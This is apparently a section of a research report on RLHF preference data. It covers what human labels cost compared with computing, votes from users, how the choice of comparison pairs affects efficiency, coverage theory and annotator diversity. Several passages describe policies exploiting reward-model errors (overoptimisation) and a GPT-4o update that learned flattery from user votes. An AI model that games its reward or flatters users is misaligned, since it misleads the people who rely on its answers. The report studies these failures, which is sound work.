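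The two totals cover different things. The labelling total counts vendors' revenue from all their customers, for all four kinds of data and for evaluations. The computing total covers only the final training runs of six models, and leaves out experiments, failed runs and unreleased models. The labelling total also omits smaller vendors and annotators whom developers employ directly, so the true cost of human data could be higher than the estimate.

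A rough reconstruction shows that the ratio depends heavily on which models are counted. Scale AI and Surge AI together reportedly took in about $1.9 billion in 2024. If that was roughly the labelling total, a ratio of 3.1 implies about $600 million of computing, or $100 million for each of the six models. GPT-4.5 is not among them because OpenAI released it in 2025, but Epoch AI thinks its training run probably lasted from May to September 2024. Epoch estimates that the run used 40,000 to 100,000 chips for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip per hour. With 70,000 chips for 120 days at $2 an hour, it would have cost about $400 million. Including it would lower the ratio from 3.1 to 1.9.

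The result reverses when research is counted as well as final training runs. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI alone spent about $5 billion on computing for research and training in 2024. The combined revenue of Scale AI and Surge AI was less than 40% of that. Financial statements published in Where's Your Ed At's *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* put OpenAI's total research and development expenses for 2024 at $7.81 billion, which is consistent with Epoch's estimate.

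Zhu and Kang also report that labelling costs grew 88-fold between 2023 and 2024, while computing costs grew 1.3-fold. Total spending on labelling cannot have grown that much. If developers spent $1.9 billion on it in 2024, 88-fold growth would mean they spent only about $22 million in 2023, and by Lambert's estimate the preference data for Llama 2 alone would account for more than a third of that. Zhu and Kang attribute most of the growth factor to Mercor, whose annual recurring revenue reportedly rose from $1 million to $100 million, a hundredfold increase that adds only $99 million to the market. They do not expect such growth to continue.

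The 3.1 ratio of human data costs to computing costs looks very different against total computing budgets in 2026. Anthropic spent $8.945 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of the year, according to its stock market filing, covered in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). In the same period, all the foundation model developers together paid Mercor $559 million, about 6% of that amount. Anthropic's total includes running models for customers as well as training them, but even if only half of it went to research and training, Mercor's revenue from developers would be just 12.5% of that half. At a ratio of 3.1 to its total computing spending, Anthropic would have spent nearly $28 billion on human data in six months, well above its revenue of $16.3 billion.

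OpenAI's forecasts also suggest that human data probably costs a frontier developer a few cents for every dollar it spends on computing. The Decoder's *OpenAI has reportedly misjudged its cash burn by $80 billion* gives a forecast of up to $19 billion for training in 2026. A data budget of $500 million would be less than 3% of that, and $1 billion would be about 5%.

Zhu and Kang's comparison makes more sense for a team that adds a short stage of reinforcement learning to an existing model. Their first example, the Chinese reasoning model MiniMax-M1, used $500,000 of computing and about 140,000 training samples. At an assumed $100 per sample, human-produced data would have cost $14 million, or 28 times as much as the computing. Their second, SkyRL-SQL, a model that writes database queries, used $360 of computing and 600 annotations, which they value at $60,000. They point out that data would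 still cost more than computing in both cases if their prices were ten times too high.

Zhu and Kang calculate what human labels would have cost MiniMax, which did not itemise its labelling costs. The $100 price is for expert work with a checkable answer. At $1.75 each, the price of an ordinary preference comparison, MiniMax's 140,000 samples would have cost $245,000, about half as much as the computing. How labelling costs compare with computing costs therefore depends on what kind of data a team needs and whether people have to produce it.

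### Votes from users

Developers can also collect preferences almost for free by asking their users. A developer can show a user two responses and ask which is better, or put thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under a single response. The developer pays to compute any extra response but pays nothing for the vote. ChatGPT has more than 900 million weekly users, according to TechSpot. If one in 10,000 of them voted once a week, OpenAI would receive 90,000 votes weekly, close to the number of comparisons that cost $175,400 in the earlier budget.

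Arena, formerly LMArena, collects votes from volunteers on a public website. A visitor enters a prompt, reads responses from two unnamed models and picks one before learning which models wrote them. Arena makes its money by selling evaluations to model developers and other companies, and in January 2026 it reported annualized revenue of more than $30 million from this business. That is a small fraction of Mercor's revenue, but Arena does not have to pay two-thirds of it to contractors, as Mercor does.

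One clear advantage of user votes over paid comparisons is that people vote on questions they wanted answered. But nobody screens or instructs these voters, and few have a reason to check facts before they vote. They may notice a mistake only later, or never. Style also affects votes. When Arena's researchers adjusted their rankings for length and formatting in 2024, length had the largest effect of the features they measured. Longer responses may contain more useful information, but a model can also learn to pad its answers. Users may also reward flattery, which became a problem in a 2025 update to GPT-4o that OpenAI had trained partly on user votes.

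User votes can push training toward harmful responses. A user who really wants help with a bank robbery will probably vote for the response that provides it. Anthropic asked its red-teamers to choose the more harmful response, so it could reverse their choices, but a developer can't tell which user votes to reverse.

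## What more comparisons buy, and how to choose them

Evidence from late 2024 suggested that RLHF gained little from extra data. In *Does RLHF Scale?*, Hou, Du and colleagues (2024) trained more than 20 models with 9 to 200 billion parameters. When they trained policies on over 200,000 prompts, the reward kept rising, but scores on mathematics and coding tests improved quickly and then levelled off. Larger policies also gained less from the same reward model. The average improvement on reasoning tests was 4.4% at 9 billion parameters and 1.9% at 200 billion.

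In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) take this to mean that even a large increase in preference data barely helps. But that experiment used no human labels for its prompts, only scores from a fixed reward model. When Hou and colleagues trained the reward model itself on more labelled solutions to mathematics problems, it got better at picking correct ones. They suspect that errors in the reward model stop policies from improving further.

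ByteDance researchers saw a similar plateau with far more prompts. In *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2025), they added 5 million prompts to an existing million, and performance did not improve. The reward model scored the policy's response above a reference answer on about 90% of the new prompts, but when the researchers read the high-scoring responses, they found that many were worse than the reference. The extra prompts had mostly given the policy more opportunities to overoptimise. The overall test score rose by 1.1 when the researchers kept only the lowest-scoring tenth of the new prompts and trained on code and mathematics first. A developer that wants more from RLHF therefore has to improve the reward model, and additional comparisons can help with that.

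### Diminishing returns from labels

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, measured how the benefit grows with the number of comparisons. A reward model with 70 billion parameters stood in for the annotators and labelled up to 300,000 pairs of responses to 1,000 prompts. The researchers trained much smaller reward models on these labels, used them to select better responses, and had the large model score the result. The improvement closely followed this formula:

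gain ∝ √min(log M, K)

M is the number of comparisons and K is the limit on the policy's KL divergence from the reference model.

A simple model explains the logarithm. Suppose the quality of each response is an independent draw from a bell curve. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, so a policy can do no better than pick the best of 2M draws. On average, that best draw is at most √(2 ln(2M)) standard deviations above the mean. This limit is 4.5 standard deviations for 10,000 comparisons, 4.9 for 100,000 and 5.4 for a million. At the earlier price of $1.75 per comparison, going from 10,000 to 100,000 costs about $160,000, and going from 100,000 to a million costs about $1.6 million. Each step raises the limit by about half a standard deviation.

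The KL limit sets a separate ceiling of √(2K) standard deviations. With 100,000 comparisons, the two ceilings are equal when K is about 12. If the policy is held closer to the reference model than this, it cannot use all the information in the labels. Letting it move much further risks overoptimisation.

The derivation assumes that a comparison gives no information about responses outside the pair, but a real reward model extrapolates to other responses. The derivation also assumes that the developer chooses all the pairs before seeing any labels. This is called offline collection, as when a developer orders a dataset and then trains on it.

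A developer could also spend part of the money on written demonstrations. Wang, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation Budget Allocation from Small to Large LLMs*, tried different splits of up to 15,000 examples between demonstrations and the later reinforcement learning or DPO stage. On most tasks, between 55% and 75% of the possible splits came within 10% of the best result, so the split need not be exact.

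### Collecting labels while the model trains

Asghari and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared offline collection with three methods that gather labels during training. All four started from the same 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, which had been trained on demonstrations but not with RLHF.

| Method | Model that writes the responses | When training happens | Choice of pair |
|---|---|---|---|
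| Offline | The starting model | Once, after all the labels are in | Random |
| Periodic | The latest policy | From scratch after every 25,600 labels | Random |
| Online | The current policy | After every 64 labels | Two of 16 responses at random |
| Information-directed exploration | The current policy | After every 64 labels | The two of 16 responses whose comparison should teach the most |

With offline collection, annotators read only the starting model's responses, even though training will change how the model writes. The online methods use on-policy data, meaning comparisons between responses sampled from the current version of the model being trained. Bai and colleagues' weekly updates in 2022 were a step in this direction, but retraining both models from scratch is too expensive to do often. The online methods instead make small adjustments to the existing models.

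One round of information-directed exploration works as follows:

1. The policy writes 16 responses to each of 64 prompts, which gives 120 possible pairs per prompt.
2. For each pair, the reward model estimates the chance that an annotator would prefer one response to the other, and how unsure it is of that estimate.
3. The annotator compares only the pair with the greatest uncertainty for each prompt, making 64 choices in all.
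4. The reward model trains on those choices.
5. The policy trains on the updated reward model's judgements of the labelled pairs and of the highest- and lowest-scoring responses. It then does the same with 64 new prompts that no annotator sees.

An ordinary reward model cannot do the second step because it gives only one score per response. Asghari and colleagues added 100 small scoring networks to theirs, which increased its size by less than 5%. The networks start with different random weights and learn from the same choices, so their predictions tend to match on pairs where those choices are enough to determine the answer and to differ on the rest. The method selects the pair for which the predictions vary most.

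Suppose all 100 networks predict a 50% chance that people prefer poem A of the two goldfish poems from earlier. The variance of their predictions is zero, so another vote would provide little information. If half the networks instead predict 90% and half predict 10%, the average is still 50%, but the variance is 0.16 and a vote would help show which half is right. The method can therefore distinguish a comparison on which people are divided from one that the reward model has not yet learned to predict.

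In a real example from Asghari and colleagues, the prompt asks whether a comment about drinking water is positive or negative. The least informative pair of responses was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", while the most informative was "positive" and "Neutral." If pairs were selected at random, annotators would spend some of their time on pairs like the first.

Earlier online methods improved for a while and then collapsed. The policy update raises or lowers a response's probability by an amount that depends on the reward model's predicted chance that the response wins, minus one half. Asghari and colleagues prevented the collapse by adding a small positive constant to this difference. They also tried online methods without a separate reward model, but these did not perform as well.

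### From 200,000 labels to 20,000

Information-directed exploration needed fewer than 20,000 choices to match offline RLHF trained on 200,000. Asghari and colleagues measured performance by how often the trained policy's response beat the starting model's on 1,000 new prompts. They attribute the improvement to both the on-policy responses and the selection of pairs.

Buying a tenth as many labels cuts spending by less than a factor of ten, because some costs are fixed. In the earlier budget for 100,000 comparisons, instructions and paid trials cost $35,400 however many labels the developer bought, and everything else came to $1.40 per label. On those figures, 200,000 labels would cost about $315,000 and 20,000 would cost about $63,000, or a fifth as much.

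Asghari and colleagues also forecast that a million labels collected their way would match a billion collected offline. A billion labels at $1.40 each would cost $1.4 billion, more than Hovde estimates a leading developer spends on all human data in a year, so nobody is likely to test this directly. To make the forecast, they fitted a two-parameter curve to each method's results and, for offline RLHF, extended it to 5,000 times as many labels as the experiment used.

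Such a forecast is fragile because the offline curve is so flat. In the bell-curve calculation above, going from a million comparisons to a billion raises the ceiling on quality by only 21%, and going to 100 million raises it by 15%. A difference of about 6% in quality would therefore separate a thousandfold advantage from a hundredfold one. The tenfold figure is much more reliable because it compares two runs the researchers carried out.

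Even that figure comes from simulated annotators. A reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback made all the choices and also graded the finished policies, so a policy that learned to exploit the reward model's mistakes would have had a higher win rate. The simulator also chose according to the Bradley-Terry formula with one consistent set of preferences, while real annotators' preferences differ. Asghari and colleagues used a simulator much larger than the policy so that its preferences would be hard to learn, but they did not test the method with people or on a policy with more than 9 billion parameters.

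Real annotators would also have to label comparisons during the training run. At the pace of Liu and colleagues' team, 20,000 labels would take seven to ten weeks, with both models updating roughly once per working hour. The batched vendor contracts that Lambert describes suit the periodic method better.

### When random pairs do just as well

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found almost no benefit from choosing pairs with a selection rule instead of at random. The researchers trained four models of up to 7 billion parameters with an online version of DPO, using language models and reward models as judges. In every run the current policy wrote the responses, and the researchers varied only how they picked pairs. The selection rule did not consistently raise win rates, and it made each round take about 20 times as long.

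Their explanation is that a modern model's own responses are already varied and relevant enough for it to learn well from random pairs. If so, most of the advantage that Asghari and colleagues found would come from on-policy data. But the two papers tested different selection rules. Oh and colleagues first picked the prompts on which the policy's responses were least predictable, then picked the pairs that the policy already scored furthest apart. A large gap in scores means a confident prediction, so this second step favors nearly the opposite of what the 100 networks are used to find. Their result is good evidence against that rule, but weaker evidence against selection in general.

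The selection rule did help in one case. When Gemma-2B was trained on harmlessness data with a safety-trained judge, its scores on general benchmarks fell by an average of 9.6 points under random selection, because some runs collapsed, but stayed level under the rule.

The extra computing time also matters less when people supply the labels. Wang and colleagues estimate that training costs at most $0.0003 per example for models of up to 8 billion parameters, compared with $0.50 to $1 for a human annotation. Multiplying the training cost by 20 adds about 0.6 cents to each label. For AI feedback at a tenth of a cent per label, the same increase would make selection several times as expensive as the label.

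Theory also suggests that the choice of rule matters. Li and Yan (2025), in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, analysed methods that favour responses whose quality is uncertain but might be high. In their example, there is one good response and two bad ones, and it is uncertain how the bad ones compare with the good one, so the method keeps sampling the bad ones. It can then spend a very long time mostly comparing the bad responses with each other, which does nothing to resolve the uncertainty. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, argue that many existing rules come from classical experimental design and do not suit preference data. They report that their own rules need fewer labels on real-world preference datasets.

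### Pairing responses like chess players

A simpler way to choose pairs comes from chess. In a Swiss tournament, players with similar scores meet in each round, so few games are mismatches. *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* (Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos, 2025) adapts this into a method called Swiss InfoGain. The method favors pairs with a high value of p(1 − p), where p is the estimated chance that one item beats the other. This value is 0.25 for an even match and 0.09 when one item has a 90% chance of winning.

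In a simulation of 100 items with hidden quality scores, the Swiss InfoGain tournament used fewer than 2,500 comparisons on average. Fitting a Bradley-Terry model to random pairs took more than 17,500 comparisons to recover the scores more accurately than the tournament did, so the tournament used about 86% fewer.

RLHF is unlikely to save as much this way. A hundred items form only 4,950 pairs, so the random method compared each pair three or four times, and even the tournament compared each item up to 50 times. RLHF usually compares a response once and relies on the reward model to generalise to others. Also, p(1 − p) is highest for an even match, whether people are divided or the method has little data. With real annotators, the tournament could therefore use many votes on questions of taste that more votes would not settle.

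### How a small human share steers millions of pairs

For Skywork-Reward-V2, Liu and colleagues collected 40 million pairs from public datasets and used a relatively small number of human judgements to decide which of the existing labels to trust.

The researchers first had annotators check a small set of pairs. Language models then labelled a larger set. The researchers trained a reward model on the larger set and tested it against the human labels. For each mistake the reward model made, they retrieved up to eight similar pairs from the unchecked pool. Language models labelled these too, using similar human-labelled pairs as examples. The researchers repeated this cycle eight times and collected about a million pairs.

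After that, the process ran without people. It checked the remaining pairs by comparing labels from the best reward model so far, a second reward model trained only on human-verified pairs, and the language models. When people reviewed random samples, they agreed with 86% of the labels the reward models had kept and 92% of those they had reversed. The final training set contained 26 million pairs.

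The resulting reward model, with 8 billion parameters, averaged 85.8 on seven benchmarks, compared with 73.8 for the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion. When Liu and colleagues used it to train Llama 3.1 8B with reinforcement learning, the policy's average on four chat benchmarks rose from 33.2 to 40.9. Training with the best of their older reward models raised the average to 34.4.

Adding 12 million unchecked pairs to the starting data barely changed the reward model's score, but a reward model trained on about 290,000 curated pairs beat the earlier 70-billion-parameter model. Training on all the popular public datasets together gave slightly worse results than training on the best one alone.

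Liu and colleagues report that fewer than 500,000 pairs went through full human verification. At their stated pace of 2,000 to 3,000 annotations a week, the team would have completed 78,000 to 117,000 in nine months (about 39 weeks), so 100,000 is a more realistic estimate than the upper limit of 500,000. That would make the human-verified share about 0.4% of the final data, rather than the "couple percent" they mention.

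Giving annotators guidance and tools mattered more than simply using humans instead of language models. In an early test, filtering the data with language models alone raised the reward model's score by 0.1 points. Annotators who saw only the conversation and the two responses, as in ordinary RLHF, raised it by 0.4. They raised it by 1.1 when they also had notes on what a good response to that prompt should contain, and by 3.2 when they could also use search engines and language models to check facts and code.

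### What better selection cannot supply

Choosing pairs well lets a developer learn more from each vote, which helps when votes are scarce. It does not make the votes more accurate. Crowdworkers who cannot judge a chemistry answer still cannot judge it when an algorithm picks the pair. The full Skywork protocol also takes more time per pair than a quick vote.

Information-directed exploration also chooses only among responses that the current policy generates. If the policy almost never produces a certain kind of answer, good or bad, that kind will rarely be among the 16, however useful a comparison with it would be.

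The prompts are a greater constraint. Hou and colleagues found that, for the same number of labelled solutions, a reward model learned more from many questions with a few solutions each than from fewer questions with many solutions each. The information-directed method does not look for new prompts. Asghari and colleagues gave it 200,000 from an internal collection, covering subjects such as writing, coding and science. They list prompt selection, longer conversations and AI agents as future work.

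Some of the other methods do select prompts, but only from an existing pool. Shen and colleagues filtered 5 million prompts they had gathered, and Liu and colleagues searched public datasets in which over 95% of the pairs are in English. If nobody has written a prompt about how to store insulin on a long flight, annotators using these methods won't compare answers to one.

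## What coverage means in preference data

Coverage is how well the training data represents the prompts the trained model will receive and the responses it will produce. A dataset with no questions about insulin lacks a kind of prompt. A dataset can also lack a kind of response, even to a prompt that hundreds of annotators have seen. Theorists measure this second failure with the coverage coefficient.

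### The coverage coefficient

For a policy π, the coefficient is:

C = max π(y|x) / μ(y|x), over all prompts x and responses y

μ is the distribution that produced the labelled responses, often the reference model. The ratio is how often the policy writes a response divided by how often μ produces it. Suppose 1% of the labelled goldfish poems were limericks, but the trained policy writes a limerick 40% of the time. The ratio for limericks is 40, so C is at least 40.

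If the policy generates each response as often as annotators saw it, C is 1. A large C means the policy generates at least one response far more often than annotators saw it, so the reward for that response is based on few labels. If the policy generates a response that μ never produces, C is infinite.

Because C is a maximum, one badly covered response makes it large, even if the policy seldom produces that response. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) instead averages the ratio over the policy's own responses. For the limericks, this average is about 16.

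### Full coverage and coverage of one good policy

Full coverage means that one moderate value of C holds for every policy that training could produce, and no real dataset comes close to this. If a model can write N different responses to a prompt, at least one of them has a probability of 1/N or less, and a policy that always gives that response has a coefficient of at least N. For ten-word answers from a vocabulary of 10,000 words, N is 10^40.

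Coverage of one good policy is a much weaker condition. The labelled responses must include the kinds that some good policy would produce, but they can leave out everything else.

In *The Importance of Online Data*, Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) worked out how much coverage two families of methods need. Offline methods such as DPO train only on the labelled pairs. In this paper, "online" methods are forms of ordinary RLHF with a reward model. They need no new human labels during training, unlike the online collection that Asghari and colleagues tested.

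| What the labelled responses cover | DPO | RLHF with a reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Every possible policy | Guaranteed | Guaranteed |
| Every policy within a set KL divergence of the reference model | Can fail without limit | Guaranteed |
| One good policy | Can fail without limit | Probably no useful guarantee (a conjecture) |

"Guaranteed" means that the policy falls short of the best possible one by at most a constant times C√ε, where ε is the reward's average squared error on the reference model's responses. For RLHF, C only has to apply to policies near the reference model, so it can be much smaller.

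Song and colleagues use an example with only three possible responses to prove that DPO can learn a reward that is accurate on all the labelled data and still produce a terrible policy. Suppose the reference model answers a question "yes" or "no" but never "maybe", and the rewards that DPO's policy implies for "yes" and "no" are both 0.1 too low. With β at 0.1, this multiplies each answer's probability by exp(−1), or 0.37. The two probabilities then add up to 37%, and the other 63% goes to "maybe", which no annotator has read. The error doesn't show up in the labelled pairs, because they depend only on the difference between the two rewards, which is still correct.

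Real language models give every text some probability, so a response that the reference model never writes is an idealisation. RLHF avoids this failure because it applies the KL penalty to the responses the policy writes, whereas DPO applies it only to the labelled ones. Song and colleagues added a penalty like RLHF's to DPO, using new, unlabelled responses. With the same human comparisons, a 2.8-billion-parameter model's win rate on a summarisation task rose from 44% to 51%, and its KL divergence fell from 69 to 49.

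A limit on KL divergence can still let a policy make a rare response far more common. For example, a policy can raise a response from one in 2.2 million outputs to one in a hundred, a 22,000-fold increase, with a KL divergence of only 0.09. For this reason, Song and colleagues doubt that coverage of one good policy is enough for ordinary RLHF.

### A rare response that takes over

Suppose that one kind of response makes up 1 in 10,000 of the reference model's outputs. It is exactly as good as the others, but the reward model overrates it by one point and scores everything else correctly. The best policy multiplies each response's weight by exp(r/β), so with β at 0.1 the rare response's weight grows by a factor of e^10, or about 22,000:

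share = (0.0001 × 22,026) / (0.0001 × 22,026 + 0.9999) = 69%

| β | Multiplier | Share of the best policy's outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.03% |
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 0.07% |
| 0.2 | 148 | 1.5% |
| 0.1 | 22,000 | 69% |
| 0.05 | 485 million | Over 99.99% |

The rare response's share of outputs rises abruptly as the reward model's error grows relative to β. It reaches half when the error divided by β equals the logarithm of the odds against the response, which here is 9.2. With β at 0.001, the value Bai and colleagues used, an error of a hundredth of a point would be enough to raise the share to 69%.

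An ordinary accuracy test would almost certainly miss the problem, because only about two of 10,000 test pairs sampled from the reference model would contain the rare response. Yet training raises the average overrating across all outputs from 0.0001 points to 0.69. If the response were actually one point worse than the others and the reward model overrated it by two points, it would make up the same share of outputs after training, and average quality would fall by 0.69 points.

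The likelihood of such an error depends on how many labelled comparisons include the rare response. With 10,000 comparisons, about two would include it, and a score estimated from two votes has a standard error of about 1.4 points. With 100,000, about 20 would include it and the standard error would fall to 0.45, so an overrating of one point would be unusual for any given kind of response. But there may be many rare kinds. If there were a thousand, chance alone would lead the reward model to overrate about a dozen of them by a point or more, and training would favour those. This assumes that the reward model learns about each kind only from its own comparisons. A real one also generalises from other responses, which could reduce these errors or add to them.

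Real training also stops before it reaches the best policy, and it can only reinforce responses that the policy generates. These limits give only limited protection at scale. Bai and colleagues trained on about 506,000 prompts, so with one response to each, a 1-in-10,000 response would appear about 50 times even before training made it more common.

### Overoptimisation

In this example the reward model's score rises while quality stays flat or falls, which is overoptimisation. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured it systematically. As Aouad and colleagues did later, they used a large "gold" reward model in place of people, both to label comparisons for smaller reward models and to check the results of optimising against those. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score under reinforcement learning followed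 this curve:

gold score = d(a − b log d)

As optimisation continues, the larger reward model's score rises, peaks and then falls, while the smaller reward model's score keeps climbing. In one set of runs, with 90,000 comparisons and a 1.2-billion-parameter policy, the same value of the coefficient *a* fitted reward models of every size. The coefficient *b* was smaller for larger reward models, so they could withstand more optimisation. Gao and colleagues found no equally simple rule for the number of comparisons, but Aouad and colleagues later supplied one.

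Overoptimisation might happen because the dataset lacks the necessary information, or because the training method uses it badly. Huang and colleagues argue that the method is often at fault because the KL penalty is too weak. The penalty is β times the average logarithm of the coverage ratio. In the rare-response example, that average is only 5.7, while the average ratio is about 4,700. If the penalty were β times the average ratio, the rare response would grow only sixfold, to 0.06% of outputs instead of 69%.

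A penalty on the average ratio is essentially a penalty on the chi-squared divergence, another measure of how far apart two distributions are. Huang and colleagues combine it with the KL penalty in a method called χPO, which changes one line of DPO. They prove that χPO can do about as well as any policy that the labelled data cover well. However, the penalty also limits how much training can raise the probability of a rare response, even when that response is better. The proof assumes that people's preferences fit a single score per response. Huang and colleagues show that when this assumption fails, coverage of one good policy is not enough for any method.

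Another common defence is to combine several reward models. In its review of earlier work, *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) reports that this makes training more robust but leaves some blind spots that a policy can exploit.

### What the theorems of 2026 assume

Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, bound the difference between how good a policy looks on a finite test and how good it really is. Their bound has three parts:

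error ≤ sampling error + √(average ratio) × √L + clipping error

L is the reward model's mean squared error on the kind of data it was trained on. The sampling error comes from testing on a limited number of prompts and responses. The clipping error comes from capping extreme log-ratios, which developers often do to keep training stable, and more test data does not remove it.

For the rare response, √L is 0.01 and the square root of the average ratio is about 69. Their product is 0.69, exactly the amount by which the reward model overestimates the policy. A plausible error can therefore reach the middle term. The middle term assumes that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that the policy never writes anything the labelled distribution could not have produced. L is also hard to measure from preference comparisons.

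Li, Yi and colleagues (2026) prove a more hopeful result in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*. As the number of training prompts n grows, the policy's shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, apart from logarithmic factors, so four times as many prompts would roughly halve it. But they assume that the true rewards are known and are a weighted sum of fixed features of the prompt and response. They also assume that any part of a new example's features that the training prompts leave uncovered shrinks at least as fast as 1/n. This second assumption rules out gaps in coverage that persist as the dataset grows, so the theorem doesn't show that adding prompts will keep improving coverage.

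Collecting labels during training can improve coverage. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) shows that the error of offline methods falls slowly, as √(C/n) for n comparisons and a suitable coverage coefficient C. With on-policy data, a first batch of roughly C comparisons is enough to move the policy towards better responses, so the next batch covers them better. The analysis requires real-time feedback, which the paper suggests getting from AI.

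*A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses "coverage" differently, to mean the average number of attempts a model needs to produce a best possible response. In one constructed case, the model needs no more than six attempts at first, but the number becomes exponentially large during training, even as the average reward keeps rising, because other fairly good responses crowd out the best one. A KL penalty towards the original model does not prevent this, but repeatedly resetting the reference model to the latest policy does. The analysis uses the true reward. With a learned reward model, each reset would also let the policy move further from the responses that people labelled, so the preference data could cover the policy's responses less well.

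### Prompts, responses, settings and people

Suppose a chat model tells a traveller to pack insulin in checked luggage, where it can freeze. The coverage gap behind this advice could be in any of four places.

**Prompts.** The dataset may contain no questions about travelling with medicine. Tang and colleagues show that their coverage term is at most the product of one factor for prompts and another for responses. If medical questions make up 0.1% of the labelled prompts but 10% of the prompts in use, the prompt factor is 3.3. If the labelled prompts include no medical questions, the factor is infinite. Aouad and colleagues use a similar quantity, p, for the share of possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. In their model, if only 1% of responses are relevant to a new prompt, 100,000 comparisons are worth about as much as 1,000 would be if every response were relevant. The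 ceiling on improvement then falls from 4.9 standard deviations to 3.9.

**Responses.** Annotators may have seen many questions about insulin, but always with two responses that recommend a cool bag and say nothing about the hold. Which responses appear together also matters. *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) points out that comparing a response with a much weaker one reveals little. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a response five points better than the weaker one wins 99.3% of the time, and one eight points better wins 99.97%. Telling the two stronger responses apart from these results would take hundreds of votes, whereas the better one would win 95% of direct comparisons between them.

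**Settings.** Annotators may have compared written advice, while the model is now filling in a baggage form on an airline's website. The theorems above cover one prompt and one complete response, so they do not directly describe a task in which the model's earlier actions affect its later inputs. Over such a task, small differences between the policy and the model whose responses were labelled can multiply. If the policy is 1.5 times as likely to take each of 20 steps, it is more than 3,300 times as likely to take the whole sequence.

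**People.** Perhaps none of the annotators has ever used insulin. The coverage coefficient does not reflect this, because its formula does not include the annotators. C could be 1 for every prompt and response even if all the votes came from one city. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) counts only 115 annotators behind the 169,352 English-language comparisons in Anthropic's public helpfulness and harmlessness data.

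### When the choices are too alike

The same paper gives an example of a gap in responses. Someone writes to a chatbot, "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would want a reply that affirms their faith, while others would want a secular one. If the model offers only secular replies, a religious annotator can choose the best of them, but the dataset won't record what that annotator wanted.

Zhang and colleagues, most of them at Meta, surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants chose among four responses to everyday prompts, three of which the researchers had prepared to express different values. The most important contrasts were between traditional and secular values and between security and self-expression. People's choices varied widely within every country. The researchers then gave the same prompts to 21 language models, and nearly all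 the English responses leaned towards secular values and self-expression. This range matched only 41% of people's scores. The main analysis leaves out cases where people chose the fourth response, a default one from Meta's Llama model, so it may overstate the mismatch.

Annotators usually see at most four responses to a prompt. When the researchers sampled four from the same model, the set included a traditional response only 15% of the time on average, and one emphasising security 30% of the time. Making the sampling more random did not reliably help, because responses can differ in wording and still express the same values.

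To test whether this matters for training, the researchers took prompts from PRISM, an existing dataset collected from 1,500 people, and had GPT-4o pick whichever response better matched a chosen value. Fine-tuning on these choices barely changed the models, which won about half their comparisons with the original, even when the responses came from 21 different models. When the researchers instead asked a single model to "generate four responses that represent diverse values", win rates rose to around 70–90%. GPT-4o agreed with human labels only 78–86% of the time, but it made all the choices by the same standard, so differences between annotators cannot explain the improvement. This is strong evidence that the obstacle had been the set of responses available to choose from.

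The Community Alignment dataset uses this method. It contains 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 annotators in the five countries, and two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. Pay ranged from $28 to $90 an hour, so this breadth was expensive. For 2,582 prompts, at least ten people judged the same responses, which is enough to start separating mistakes from real differences of opinion. The method widens coverage only where the model treats responses as differing in values, so it would not make the model offer a correct chemistry answer that it almost never produces.

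### Telling a gap from other faults

Bad advice about insulin can have causes other than a coverage gap. A developer can first check whether the reward model scores a correct answer higher than the bad one. If it does, the fault probably lies in how the policy was trained. If the bad answer scores higher, there are four likely explanations, each with its own test.

| Fault | What the data contain | Test | Result that points to this fault |
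|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage gap | Few or no comparisons involving this advice | The same annotators label new pairs that include it, under the same instructions | The reward model corrects itself after retraining |
| Label noise | Many relevant comparisons, with mistakes scattered at random | More people vote on the same pairs | The majority settles on the correct answer |
| Biased labels | Many relevant comparisons, in which most annotators made the same mistake | Pharmacists label the same pairs | The pharmacists reject the majority's choice |
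| Wrong objective | Choices that correctly follow the instructions, such as to pick the friendlier answer | The same annotators are asked which answer is safer | Their choices reverse |

The coverage test needs a control, since almost any extra data might help. The developer can train a second reward model with the same number of new comparisons on unrelated prompts. If only the insulin comparisons correct the score, a gap in coverage probably caused the error.

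Noise is often the easiest of these faults to overcome. When Aouad and colleagues sampled labels from the Bradley-Terry formula, 33.6% of the labels differed from the gold model's true preference. The gain from additional comparisons still followed nearly the same curve, though with a looser fit. More comparisons of the same kind average out random mistakes, but they provide little information about responses that almost never come up. If the labels are biased, more comparisons make the reward model more confident in the wrong answer.

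A gap in coverage can also look like agreement. If every reply to the grieving user is secular, annotators will always choose a secular one, and someone who sees only the votes could conclude that nobody wanted a religious reply. Asking annotators to write the reply they would have liked, or to mark when none of the options is acceptable, would show whether they wanted a secular reply or had no other choice.

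## Why harmful outputs cannot be listed in full

If a developer knew every harmful or poor response in advance, it could buy comparisons that included each one and leave no coverage gaps. The argument that no developer can do this has four premises:

1. A language model can receive too many prompts, and write too many responses, for anyone to sample them all.
2. Some failures are so rare that finding examples takes more samples than a developer can afford.
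3. Whether an output is harmful depends on who asks, why, and what happens next, and a comparison leaves most of this out.
4. Annotators miss some bad outputs even when they read them.

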